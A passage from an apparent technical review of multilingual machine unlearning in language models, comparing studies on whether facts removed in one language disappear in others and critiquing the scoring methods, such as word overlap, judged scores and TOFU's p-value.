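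They also tried removal in a language related to the taught one. For German stories, removal in Dutch reduced false answers to German questions by 27. For Urdu stories, removal in Hindi reduced false answers to Urdu questions by only 3. Each model began with 60 to 100 false answers in its taught language, so removal in Dutch eliminated 27% to 45% of them and removal in Hindi at most 5%. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts, whereas German and Dutch share one. The contrast therefore resembles the results for Hindi in Devanagari and Latin letters, although the model also saw different amounts of text in these languages during pretraining. Some of the other pairs, such as Armenian with Greek and Hausa with Somali, are too distantly related to be a good test of removal in a related language.

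### Whether removal pushes facts into other languages

The third removal used twenty languages outside the original nine, from Spanish, Japanese and Arabic to Kamba and Aymara. Several are closely related to languages among the nine. Lu and Koehn doubled the amount of data, but each language still had only about a tenth of the examples that a single-language removal would have had. False answers became less common in the three removal languages they checked. They became more common in the original languages, and more than doubled in the low-resource ones.

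Lu and Koehn conclude that unlearning "pushes fake information into other languages rather than completely removing it". They argue that learning gradually converges on something coherent across languages, while unlearning diverges and finds shortcuts that work only in the languages it uses. In their account, these shortcuts push the information into parameters that serve other languages.

The results fit the idea of a shortcut well, but they don't show that information moved, because Lu and Koehn counted answers and did not locate the stories inside the model. A rise in Armenian answers could mean that the model had become more likely to output a story it had already stored.

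This could happen in at least two ways, both of which leave the model's record of the false story in place. The retain set described the same 100 events as the false stories, so training on it may have refreshed the model's memory of each event and of the false story linked to it. A run that trained on the retain set alone would test this, but Lu and Koehn report none. Gradient ascent could also have shifted probability between languages. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making a story less likely in Spanish and Hindi makes other continuations more likely, which may include the same story in English or Armenian.

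Training instability is another possible explanation. Lu and Koehn used a small dataset for removal because the process "quickly diverges", and their safeguards were loose. In one place they describe stopping when the quality of answers about true news had fallen by more than 20%, and in another when perplexity reached 150. The ordinary Llama 3 had perplexities between about 2 and 9 on the news articles, so a model near 150 could be badly damaged. But such damage usually makes a model less able to state anything specific, so it could make the size of the increases unpredictable without explaining why the model gave more answers containing a particular false story.

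Damage to the model could more easily exaggerate the successes. Lu and Koehn do not say whether the 20% rule applied to each language separately or to an average. If a model scored 7 out of 10 in all nine languages and then fell to 1 in Hausa, its average would drop by only about 10%, and training would continue. A model that could no longer write Hausa would also give very few false answers in it.

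The retain set adds to this concern. When the forget set was in Hausa and the retain set in English, the model could satisfy both parts of the objective by getting worse at Hausa news in general, without learning to separate the false stories from the true ones. When both sets were in English, the model could not use language to tell them apart. This difference alone might explain why removal in Hausa or German left English answers intact. Adding true articles in the taught language to the retain set would show how much the difference matters.

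Later work on other models also suggests that unlearning suppresses facts rather than moving them. Xiang and colleagues found that steering a model's activations in a single direction while it answered brought back 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, across languages. One adjustment would be unlikely to restore so much knowledge across languages if unlearning had moved each fact into language-specific weights. Xiang and colleagues did not apply this test to Lu and Koehn's models.

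### The language of the answers

Lu and Koehn looked at which languages the models answered in before any removal, to explain why removal in English worked better for high-resource questions and removal in the taught language worked better for low-resource ones. Percentages add up to more than 100 because an answer could contain more than one language. For high-resource questions about true news, 89% of answers contained English, 49% the language of the question and 3% the taught language. For false answers to questions about the false stories, the figures were 62%, 46% and 30%. False answers to low-resource questions often included the taught language.

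Lu and Koehn infer that models answer questions in high-resource languages using knowledge that has transferred across languages, but answer questions in low-resource languages using knowledge still tied to the original text. *Paths Not Taken*, by Meng Lu, Ruochen Zhang and colleagues, provides some independent support for the inference about high-resource languages. They found that multilingual models answer questions in other languages by using the same recall mechanism as for English and then translating the answer. If a model answers French questions about a German story this way, removing the story in English could disrupt those answers.

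A simpler explanation for the high share of English, though, is that the models had a habit of answering in English, a form of language confusion that is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that Llama and Mistral models often answered in English when the question was in another language. Lu and Koehn's models had also just trained on 1,000 question-answer pairs, all in English.

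That habit cannot explain why the taught language appeared in 3% of answers about true news but 30% of false answers about the false stories. When a model recalled a false story, it evidently tended to answer in the taught language. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the 30% figure covers only answers that contained the false story, which the model may have produced most easily in the taught language. Even so, the result matches the earlier finding that Qwen could often retrieve a fact but express it only in the taught language.

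The removals may therefore have mainly affected the output. English removal cut false answers to high-resource questions by 63%, and 62% of those answers had contained English. The figures may be close by coincidence, but they are about what one would expect if the procedure had stopped the model from telling the stories in English and done little else. Similarly, removal in the taught language would reduce false answers to low-resource questions if the model had been giving many of those answers in that language.

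One result that doesn't fit is that removing the false news in the taught language hardly changed the number of false answers to high-resource questions, even though that language appeared in 30% of them. Perhaps the model switched to English when it could no longer use German. Lu and Koehn could check this by recording the answer languages again after removal, but they report them only for the models before removal.

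### English and the original language together

The remedy that worked was to split the forget set evenly between English and the taught language, which reduced false answers to almost nothing in all nine query languages. Before this, nearly half of the false answers to questions in high-resource languages had been at least partly in the language of the question. The combined removal must therefore have stopped the model from repeating in French the false stories it was taught in German, even though the forget set contained no French examples. Blocking output in English and German would not be enough to do that, so the procedure must have changed something that French questions also depended on, which counts against fully separate storage.

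The counts do not show that the procedure erased a shared record, because blocking a step that all the languages use would give the same counts. Lu and Koehn did not test whether further training or a decoder could recover the stories. Gibberish also counts as the absence of a false answer, and removal in several languages produced more gibberish on the 174-language benchmark.

The remedy requires the developer to know which language the false stories came from. Lu and Koehn report that a larger mixture of languages also works as long as it includes English and the original language. They suggest finding the original language by translating a known false story into several languages and looking for the version with unusually low perplexity. In the two cases they present, German and Armenian, the original language stood out clearly. This method requires a copy of the story, so it would not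 help a developer who doesn't know which stories got through the filter.

### One model and 100 stories

All these results come from a single base model. Another model with more Hausa in its pretraining data might connect Hausa to English more closely, and the contrast between Xiang and colleagues' two models shows how much this can vary. Lu and Koehn repeated the removal of German stories in German with five settings for the size of the update and saw no significant difference. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one setting, but this doesn't show that it holds for other models.

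With 100 questions, a count of 11 has a margin of error of about 6 in either direction. Percentage changes are especially unreliable when the starting count is low, as it was for stories taught in Hausa and tested in other languages. Going from 6 false answers to 13 is a 117% increase.

Machine translation adds some uncertainty to the results for low-resource languages. One system translated the articles and another, GPT-4, translated the questions. If they translated a name or key term differently in Hausa or Armenian, the model might fail to connect a question with a story it had learned. Weak spread of the false news between languages would then be partly due to poor translation.

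Each false story also appeared in only one language. Lu and Koehn acknowledge that real false news often circulates in several at once, which could lead a model to form several copies of a story or strengthen a shared one. The models learned the stories in brief training after pretraining, from 20 rewrites of each. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that tests on facts added this way may make unlearning look more reliable than it is, although the evidence comes from only one dataset. If so, the combined remedy might do worse on facts that a model learned during pretraining. The failure of English-only removal would be at least as serious, since it occurred under conditions that should have made removal easier.

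## Facts taught in many languages and removed in one

A widely reported fact, such as the date of an Olympic opening ceremony, appears on the web in dozens of languages, so a model can learn it separately from each. Some experiments imitate this by training a model on every fact in every test language, and then remove the facts in only one language.

Recall starts high in every language under this design, so a drop after removal is easy to see. But the results are harder to interpret than after teaching in one language, because the model may have stored a separate German record of the facts. German recall that survives a removal in English could come from that record or from a path that the removal did not block. If German recall falls while retained facts survive, the two languages must share something, even though the model could have stored the facts separately in each.

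### An early claim that removal does not transfer

In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) gave early evidence that removal in one language need not carry over to others. After they unlearned English sentences in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the share of tokens it correctly predicted from the preceding tokens did not drop significantly for the same sentences in other languages.

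This is weak evidence about how models store facts, because Choi and colleagues used pretrained models without teaching them anything first. There is also no sign that the models had memorized the forget sentences. The 3-billion-parameter BLOOM correctly predicted 35.8% of tokens in the English forget sentences and 36.6% in other English sentences. If it had memorized the forget sentences, it would have scored higher on them. The removal mostly reduced the model's general skill at predicting certain English sentences, and there was no particular reason for that to affect Spanish.

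They also tested 32 facts like "Paris is the capital of France". BLOOM ranked the right answer first for 16 of them in English, 9 in French and 3 in Hindi. Nobody knows which languages it learned the facts it got right from.

Their remedy was to remove the facts in all languages at once, using a retain loss that adapts to how well the model knows each language. In the notation used earlier, the retain loss is

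$$L_{\text{retain}} = \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right) + (1-\kappa)\,L(D_R,\theta)$$

The first term penalizes the model for departing from the frozen original's predictions, and the second is ordinary training on the retain set. The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the original model gives to the actual tokens of a retained text. If the original predicts a French sentence well, $\kappa$ is high and the new model mainly copies the original's predictions. The new model learns more from the text itself when those predictions are poor and less worth copying, as they might be for a Telugu sentence. Gradient ascent on the forget set makes the model forget, and each training step uses randomly chosen languages.

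On BLOOM, this reduced accuracy on the 32 facts from 50% to 20% in English and from 24% to 6% on average in five other high-resource languages. Accuracy on other English facts stayed at about 47%. Gradient difference reduced English accuracy on the 32 facts slightly more, but it also lowered accuracy on the other facts to 41%. The new method had no effect in Hindi, where the model still got an average of three facts right.

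### Ten languages in Aya Expanse

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran a much more direct test. They translated TOFU's questions about invented authors from English into French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian, then fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on the full set in all ten languages. They then tried to remove two of the invented authors (40 questions) from this model in one language at a time. A retain-only model had the same fine-tuning without those two authors.

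They conclude that the effects of unlearning are mostly specific to the removal language, with partial transfer between similar languages, but their figures also support a more complicated reading. The next table shows their results for removal in English as residual access, calculated as in the 174-language benchmark. The underlying score is the probability of the correct answer, averaged per token. The middle column shows gradient difference with an added penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

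| Query language | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10% | −10% | 18% |
| French | 16% | 3% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 23% | 11% | 77% |
| Korean | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Russian | 45% | 33% | 83% |
| Japanese | 56% | 47% | 87% |
| Hebrew | 62% | 51% | 86% |
| Arabic | 65% | 54% | 90% |
| Farsi | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| Hindi | 82% | 72% | 97% |

With the penalty, removal in English eliminated nearly all of the model's gain in French, even though the model had also learned these facts from French text. General damage explains little of this, because the probability of the correct French answer fell by 86% for the removed authors and 18% for the retained ones. The result is evidence against a fully separate French copy of the facts. In Hindi, however, most of the gain survived all three methods.

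The languages fall in almost the same order in all three columns, although the amount of transfer differs greatly. Farashah and colleagues found correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between methods across all combinations of removal and query language. The order therefore probably reflects connections between languages in the model, while the method determines how far a removal spreads along them.

These connections only partly follow the relationships between languages. Farashah and colleagues compared transfer with distances in syntax, phonology and sound inventory, and found that syntax was the best predictor. Its correlation with transfer was 0.35 to 0.40, so it accounts for about 12% to 16% of the variation. Japanese and Korean, which have the most similar syntax of any pair, fit this pattern. With gradient difference, removal in either language lowered the answer's probability in the other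 by more than 60%. English and Korean affected each other about as strongly, even though they differ in syntax, family and script. Farsi and Hindi belong to the same family as English but were the two languages least affected by removal in English.

Removal in Indonesian was sometimes more effective than removal in English. With the penalty, removal in Indonesian reduced the probability of the correct English answer from 0.98 to 0.06, below the retain-only model's 0.09, while removal in English left the Indonesian probability at 0.18. The Indonesian removal did more damage to retained facts in English, lowering their probability from 0.98 to 0.81, but this drop was much smaller than the one for the removed facts.

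Individual answers suggest that transfer varies between facts as well as languages. One of the two authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City and won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model answered in French that he was born in Paris, but it still named the Prix Goncourt. Two answers are weak evidence, and the birthplace is a poor test because a model could guess it from the author's name. Still, the averages in the table may combine facts that the model lost completely with others that the removal hardly affected.

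### Stereotypes and habits of answering

Unlearning affected stereotypes differently from facts. Farashah and colleagues turned a collection of national stereotypes into multiple-choice questions, such as which nationality a "wealthy" person is, with "Unknown" among the options. They trained the model in English to avoid the stereotyped answer and prefer a neutral one. With both methods they tried, the model then chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages.

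This may have little to do with how the model stores stereotypes. The model can learn to choose "Unknown" for any question of the same form, and the researchers report that without a safeguard it also gave neutral responses to unrelated questions. The stereotypes also came from pretraining, so nobody controlled which languages the model learned them from.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of fictional actors in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each language has its own set of 200 actors, so no fact appears in two languages and the benchmark cannot test whether unlearning transfers from one language to another. It compares removing everything about an actor with removing only some facts about them. Every question contains the actor's full name.

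When Savelli and colleagues trained a small Llama model to say "I don't know" to every question about certain actors, the overlap between its answers and the true ones fell from 79.5 to 0.1 on a 100-point scale. When they trained it to refuse only questions about selected facts, the overlap fell only to 65.4. The retain-only models scored about 30 in both cases. A larger Llama model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Refusal training evidently works far better when the name alone identifies the questions to refuse. This makes it more plausible that shared names helped "I don't know" training spread between English, German and Turkish in the five-language experiment.

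### Real events in ten languages

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used real facts from Wikipedia instead of facts about invented people. They chose events from after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was unlikely to know about them already. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the facts in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai.

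The CLLPU benchmark has 800 pairs of facts, each matching a fact to remove with a similar one to keep. For example, a model might have to forget the damage done by Hurricane Helene but remember the damage done by Hurricane Milton. This is a stricter check on retained knowledge than a general test. In one part of the study, gradient ascent left the model's score on a multilingual reading test almost unchanged, at 79% compared with 81%, but destroyed most of its knowledge of the matched facts it was meant to keep.

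For 500 of the pairs, the goal is to remove the fact in every language. The next table shows results averaged over all ten removal languages. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Removed facts, removal language | Removed facts, other languages | Retained facts, removal language | Retained facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
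| Retain-only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues describe the transfer as incomplete because the removed facts scored higher in other languages than in the removal language. But the retain-only model, which never learned those facts, scored 0.21 on them. Compared with that score, the average removal went too far in every language.

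Gradient ascent in English or Japanese reduced access to the removed facts to nearly zero in all ten languages, but the model had stopped working, so these results can't be used to infer how it stores facts. After gradient ascent in English, a second model that graded the answers gave the retained facts a score of 0.0015 out of 1 in English and even less elsewhere. Gradient ascent in Arabic left an average score of 0.221 for the removed facts in the other nine languages. This is close to the score of a model that never learned the facts, so it doesn't show that removal works worst in Arabic.

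The averages also obscure large differences that depend on which language the facts were removed in. After gradient difference was applied in Bengali, the model still scored 0.519 on the removed facts in English, so most of the English knowledge survived. After it was applied in English, the model scored 0.009 on the removed facts in Bengali. On average, gradient difference also destroyed most of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, so some of the loss in Bengali is probably general damage to the model.

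NPO in English gives much clearer evidence. According to the grading model, the score for removed facts in the nine other languages fell from 0.77 to 0.04, while the score for a closely matched set of retained facts fell from 0.77 to 0.60. Like the French result in Aya, this counts against the model storing a strictly separate copy of each fact for each language, although the scores would look the same if the removal had only blocked the answers in every language.

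### Confining a removal to one language

For the other 300 pairs in CLLPU, the model should instead forget a fact in one language and still give it in the other nine. Shao and colleagues present this as a test of control and do not claim it corresponds to deleting data. If a model stored a separate copy of each fact for each language, the task would be fairly easy, because unlearning could remove one copy and leave the rest.

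All six methods failed to confine the removal to one language. In languages where the model was supposed to keep the relevant facts, its score on them fell from 0.81 to between 0.10 and 0.18. This drop is not strong evidence for shared storage, because the model also lost accuracy outside the removal language on facts it should have retained everywhere. With NPO, it scored 0.76 on those facts in the removal language but only 0.33 in the others.

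Arabic is an extreme case. After NPO in Arabic, retained facts scored 0.596 in Arabic but averaged only 0.030 in the other nine languages. In the other task, the retain-only model scored 0.21 even on facts it had never learned. The model had therefore probably stopped giving sensible answers in those nine languages, or was giving them in the wrong language. This means the loss of the removed facts in those languages is almost no evidence of whether they shared a record with Arabic.

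The training setup makes such damage likely. Both the forget set and the retain set were in the removal language, so the objective rewarded the model for preserving Arabic answers but gave no direct reward for preserving French ones. Shao and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep using only its scores in the removal language. Because the training objective did not include keeping the removed facts in other languages, the failures do not show that it is impossible to remove facts from one language alone.

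English is again an exception. After NPO in English, the grading model's score for removed facts in the other languages fell from 0.85 to 0.11, while the score for retained facts fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, so the spillover was specific to the facts being removed. This result is based on few events, since only 30 pairs of topics were divided among ten languages, but it agrees with the English result in the larger task.

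### Why the conclusions differ

Farashah and colleagues report that removal mostly stays in one language, while Shao and colleagues report that it spreads too far. Both groups used NPO on an 8-billion-parameter model taught in ten languages, so neither the general method nor the number of languages can explain the difference.

The strength of the removal probably explains much of it. Farashah and colleagues set NPO's parameter $\beta$ to 1, while Shao and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5. Under the formula given earlier, once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update by about 0.02 at $\beta = 1$, 0.18 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$. The removals in Llama could therefore continue at close to full strength long after those in Aya had almost stopped.

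The results in the removal language fit this explanation. NPO in English left Aya's probability of the correct English answer at 0.25, well above the retain-only level of 0.09, whereas in Llama it brought the probability below the retain-only level. A method that only partly removes a fact in English is unlikely to remove it fully in Hindi. Within Aya, the stronger methods also transferred much more than NPO did.

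The size of the forget set matters too. Aya was trained to forget two authors out of 200, or 1% of what it had just learned. Llama was trained to forget 500 facts and keep 500 similar ones. Undoing much of the recent training indiscriminately is one crude way to meet Llama's objective, but it would damage retained facts wherever the retain set does not protect them.

The two groups also judged success differently. Farashah and colleagues measured how far each answer's probability fell from its level before removal, so an answer that kept 70% of its probability counts as largely intact. But their score is an average per token, which understates the loss for the whole answer. After NPO in English, the French average fell from 0.96 to 0.68. For a 20-token answer with those averages, the probability of producing the exact wording would fall from about 44% to less than 0.1%, though the model might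 still state the fact in other words.

Differences between Aya and Llama could also affect the results. Cohere built Aya for many languages, and it may keep them more separate than Llama does or connect them differently. No experiment here applies the same removal to both models, so the effect of the choice of model is unknown.

### Teaching in one language or in ten

The available results do not show less transfer when facts are taught in parallel, although one might expect less because the model can form a copy in each language. When Qwen learned facts only in English, removal in another language lowered its English score by at most 17 of its 93 points. When Aya learned facts in ten languages, gradient difference in French, Korean or Indonesian lowered the probability of the correct English answer from 0.98 to between 0.29 and 0.34.

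One reason could be that parallel teaching also gives a model more paths to a fact. Qwen could rarely answer German questions about facts it had learned in English, so removal in German had few answers to suppress. Aya could already answer in French, and suppressing those answers may have changed something the model also used to answer English questions. Parallel teaching could therefore limit transfer by creating separate copies of a fact, but also increase it by adding paths to that fact.

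Comparing the two experiments cannot separate these effects because they used different models, removal methods and scores. A cleaner test would teach one model a set of facts in English only and an identical model the same facts in English and French. Researchers would then apply the same removal method in French to both models and measure how well each recalls the facts in English. To isolate the effect of teaching the facts in French, they would also need to train the first model on French text about the same people that doesn't state the facts, until it could answer French questions using what it learned in English.

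## How scoring can hide or exaggerate forgetting

Most unlearning scores compare a model's answer with a reference answer in the language of the question, so they count a fact as forgotten if the model answers correctly in another language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found that unlearning in English can cause many such answers. They taught 280 facts about 40 invented people to Alibaba's Qwen2 in English, German, Russian, Korean and Chinese, then used English examples to make it unlearn the facts about some of those people.

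### Correct answers in the wrong language

The table compares two scores after removal with gradient difference. Word overlap runs from 0 to 1. The judged score is the share of answers in which a GPT-4o model found the right information, in any language.

| Question language | Removed facts, word overlap | Removed facts, judged | Retained facts, word overlap | Retained facts, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
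| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

After the removal, Qwen2 answered almost everything in Chinese. Asked in German about Melanie Ball's education, it replied in Chinese, correctly, that she had graduated from high school. It also switched to Chinese for the people it was supposed to remember, and at least nine in ten of those answers were right. Judging only by word overlap on the removed facts, one might wrongly conclude that four languages shared a record, which the removal erased, and that Chinese had a separate copy.

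The judged scores for removed facts are less conclusive. They are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that the forget set had only 14 questions. There is also no retain-only model to compare against. Some answers are easy to guess, since the data has only two genders, three religions and three levels of education. Random guessing among the listed values would get about 20% right, or 27% if first names revealed the gender. Qwen2's 43% in English is six questions out of 14, while guessing would get about three or four right.

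To measure the switching, Hwang and colleagues cut each answer into short overlapping fragments and ran a language detector on each one. If $s_n$ is the share of fragments of length $n$ that are not in the language of the question, their score is

$$\text{N-Mix} = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6} s_n.$$

Qwen2 scored 100 on English, German and Russian questions and 96 on Korean ones.

Gradient ascent may lower the probability of the English answer without removing the fact. If a model links English closely to other languages, the lost probability can move to Chinese or Spanish words with the same meaning, which satisfies the objective. In a model with little ability in other languages, it can only move to other English words.

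To test this, they taught two Meta models in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai and again removed facts in English. On English questions, the mostly English Llama 2 scored 3.72 on N-Mix, while the multilingual Llama 3.1 scored 99.14 because it now answered in Spanish. The two models differ in many other ways, but other results also fit the hypothesis. Qwen2 hardly switched languages when it had learned the facts only in English, and neither Qwen2 nor Llama 3.1 switched when the removal covered every taught language. The hypothesis doesn't explain why Qwen2 also answered German questions in Chinese, since the removal never directly penalized German words.

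Asking in another language does not always recover a fact. In Spanish, Llama 3.1 gave Susan Ashley's birthplace correctly but called her an accountant, although she is a pilot in the data.

Word overlap can also hide forgetting. The answers follow templates such as "This person works as a pilot", so an answer with the wrong job still matches most of the words. After the English removal in the first experiment, Llama 2 scored 0.87 for word overlap on the removed facts in English and 0.90 in Korean and Russian. The judge found the right information in only 43% of the English answers and 64% of the Korean and Russian ones, a difference of about three questions. The high overlap scores in Korean and Russian therefore do not show that the model remembered the facts. They are also not evidence of leakage after a successful English removal, because the English overlap score had barely fallen.

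### Following each fact across languages

Even an accurate score can mislead if researchers average it separately for each language, because the averages don't show whether the same facts survive in each. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, address this with the Knowledge Persistence Score. It takes the facts that a model no longer gives in one language and asks how many it still gives in another. Let $c_{i,\ell}$ be 1 if the model answers fact $i$ correctly in language $\ell$, and 0 otherwise. The persistence from language $a$ to language $b$ is

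$$\text{ps}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_{i,a})\,c_{i,b}}{\sum_i (1-c_{i,a})}.$$

The full score averages this over all the comparison languages $b$.

Suppose a developer removes 100 facts in both English and Hausa, and recall falls to 30% in each language. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

| | Same facts survive | Losses unrelated | Different facts survive |
|---|---|---|---|
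| Recalled in both languages | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Recalled only in English | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Recalled only in Hausa | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Recalled in neither | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Recalled in at least one | 30 | 51 | 60 |
| Persistence from English to Hausa | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

All three cases would be reported as 30% recall in each language, yet in the last one, trying both languages would still recover 60 of the 100 facts. Erasing 70 shared records should produce the first case, but so would blocking those answers in both languages. When the losses are unrelated, persistence equals Hausa recall, so a persistence score is evidence about shared storage only when compared with recall in the second language.

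Hwang and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B about 200 invented people in eight languages, then removed some of those people in the same eight languages. They held Afrikaans and Spanish out of both steps. When they used NPO to remove 3% of the people, an average of 37% of the facts lost in one taught language survived in another. In the held-out languages, the figure was 10% when they removed 1% of the people, 12% when they removed 3%, and 15% when they removed 5%.

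The lower scores for the held-out languages do not show that removal worked better there. If the model could never state a fact in Afrikaans, that fact cannot be counted as surviving in Afrikaans after unlearning. A model that has collapsed also gets a perfect score of zero. Some of the answers counted as surviving may be guesses, and the score cannot separate these out because it has no baseline from a model trained only on the retained data.

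A second score from the same work helps detect general damage. It estimates the chance that a fact targeted for removal is missing from more languages than a retained fact, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the targeted facts were lost no more widely than the retained ones. With 1% of the people targeted for removal, NPO scored 0.91 in the taught languages but only 0.66 in the held-out ones. At 5%, the scores were 0.59 and 0.56.

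### Twelve languages and two scores that disagree

Both held-out languages in that experiment use the Latin script. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) widened the test to twelve languages in *μ²-Bench*. In one setting, they taught models the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans and held out Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In the other, they taught the facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai and held out English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu.

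The next table shows results for Google's Gemma3-12B in the first setting, with 1% of the people removed. Probability is averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, and the judged score is the percentage of answers with the right meaning. LingTea is the adaptive method that Choi and colleagues developed.

| | Taught languages, probability | Taught languages, judged | Held-out languages, probability | Held-out languages, judged |
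|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100 | 100 | 56 | 77 |
| NPO | 48 | 83 | 26 | 68 |
| LingTea | 45 | 92 | 26 | 73 |

LingTea removed more than half of what the model knew in both groups of languages when measured by probability, but very little when measured by meaning. Maini and colleagues point out that this can happen because the correct answer can become less likely and still be the most likely one, so the model continues to give it. Any measure based on probability, including residual access as the benchmarks calculate it, may therefore overstate how much a user would find missing.

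Qwen2.5-7B forgot much more. In the second setting, NPO reduced its judged score from 99 to 9 in the taught languages and from 27 to 5 in the held-out ones. Across both models, the researchers found no general pattern by script or by how much text a language has. This suggests that the script effects in the five-language experiment may depend on the model and the method.

### Unequal removal

LingTea ranked first in 72 of 84 comparisons in the held-out languages and 58 of 84 in the taught ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual removal needs methods designed for it. However, they matched the methods by how much retained knowledge survived in the taught languages and let the amount of forgetting vary. When they removed 3% of the people from Gemma in the first setting, LingTea reduced the probability in the taught languages to 50, while the other methods left it between 80 and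 93. LingTea's lead in the held-out languages could therefore come from stronger removal.

The results are mixed when the methods happened to remove about the same amount in the taught languages. In the table above, NPO and LingTea ended up almost level in both the taught and the held-out languages. In Gemma's second setting, again with 1% removed, NPO and LingTea reached 55 and 54 in the taught languages, but LingTea lowered the score in the held-out languages to 17 and NPO only to 43. LingTea's removal therefore seems to spread further in some cases, though we can't tell how often from the ranking alone.

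Whether to compare unlearning methods at equal retained knowledge or at equal removal depends on the question. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) blends each unlearned model's weights with the original's until retained knowledge is close to its earlier level, then compares how much each method removed. This suits a developer who can tolerate a fixed amount of damage. For questions about how models store facts, matching the amount removed is more useful. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, the paper behind the 174-language benchmark, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) stop each method once it has removed on average 95% of what teaching added in the removal languages, and at least 90% in each.

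Matching the removal does not prevent damage elsewhere. At that stopping point, gradient difference had removed 99.7% of the gain in the taught language. When the question and answer were both in another language, it had removed an average of 110.5% of the gain, leaving performance below the retain-only level.

### Translation errors

Bad translation can make a fact look forgotten, or make two different facts look the same. In the Spanish data from the 2025 study of language switching, both "professor" and "teacher" became "profesor", so an answer with that word cannot show which job the model learned. *Knowledge Beyond Language* translates each answer into English before judging it, so a translation mistake could cause a correct Tamil answer to be scored as forgotten.

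Both 2026 benchmarks checked their questions by translating them back into English. Back-translation is better at catching changes of meaning than awkward wording, and no native speakers reviewed the *μ²-Bench* translations. Xiang and colleagues defend close machine translation as a way to keep the content the same across languages, which is reasonable for a controlled test. Comparing recall before and after removal also helps, because a badly translated question will usually fail both times and so won't count as forgetting. However, those questions leave fewer facts that can reveal a change.

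### What TOFU's p-value compares

Later papers give conflicting accounts of what TOFU's forget quality measures. In the original benchmark, it is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retain-only model, and a high value counts as success. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes the test the same way.

Lizzo and Heck instead describe a comparison with the original model's outputs, but their figures contradict this. Comparing a model with itself would give a p-value of 1, whereas they report about $10^{-21}$ for Llama 3 before unlearning. They probably ran the standard test and described it wrongly. *SOUL* (2024) reports one minus the p-value and treats a high result as success, so its scale is the reverse of TOFU's.

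The p-value threshold also affects the conclusions. Maini and colleagues use 0.05, while Lizzo and Heck require more than 0.1. Lizzo and Heck report that FLAT, one of the methods they tested, did not make any of three models forget English facts. Its p-values were between 0.069 and 0.084, so it would have passed in all three at 0.05.

A p-value is not a measure of how much a model forgot, because it depends on the number of questions. Let $D$ be the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of truth ratios. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues give simplifies to

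$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions, which is a clear pass, but about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with 400 questions, which is a clear failure.

The test also depends on the wording of the reference answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove two TOFU authors from Llama 3.1 with gradient ascent. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still stated word for word that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. With the original reference answers in place of the paraphrased ones, the logarithm was −31.05. The test still correctly reported a failure, because even −5.03 is far below the threshold, but the rise could be misread as partial forgetting.

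A collapsed model can either pass or fail the test. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign similar probabilities to right and wrong answers, as a retain-only model might, and so pass. In Lizzo and Heck's results, collapsed models failed. After gradient ascent in English, Llama 3's general ability fell to zero on their scale, but its p-value was about as low as before unlearning.

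After gradient difference was used to remove facts in English, Llama 3's general ability score in Spanish fell from 0.59 to 0.05, while its English score was 0.59. The Spanish p-value was tiny, which the paper counts as a failure to forget. But a model that can barely function in Spanish gives little evidence that the facts survived there, which weakens the paper's conclusion that most methods fail to remove facts in other languages.

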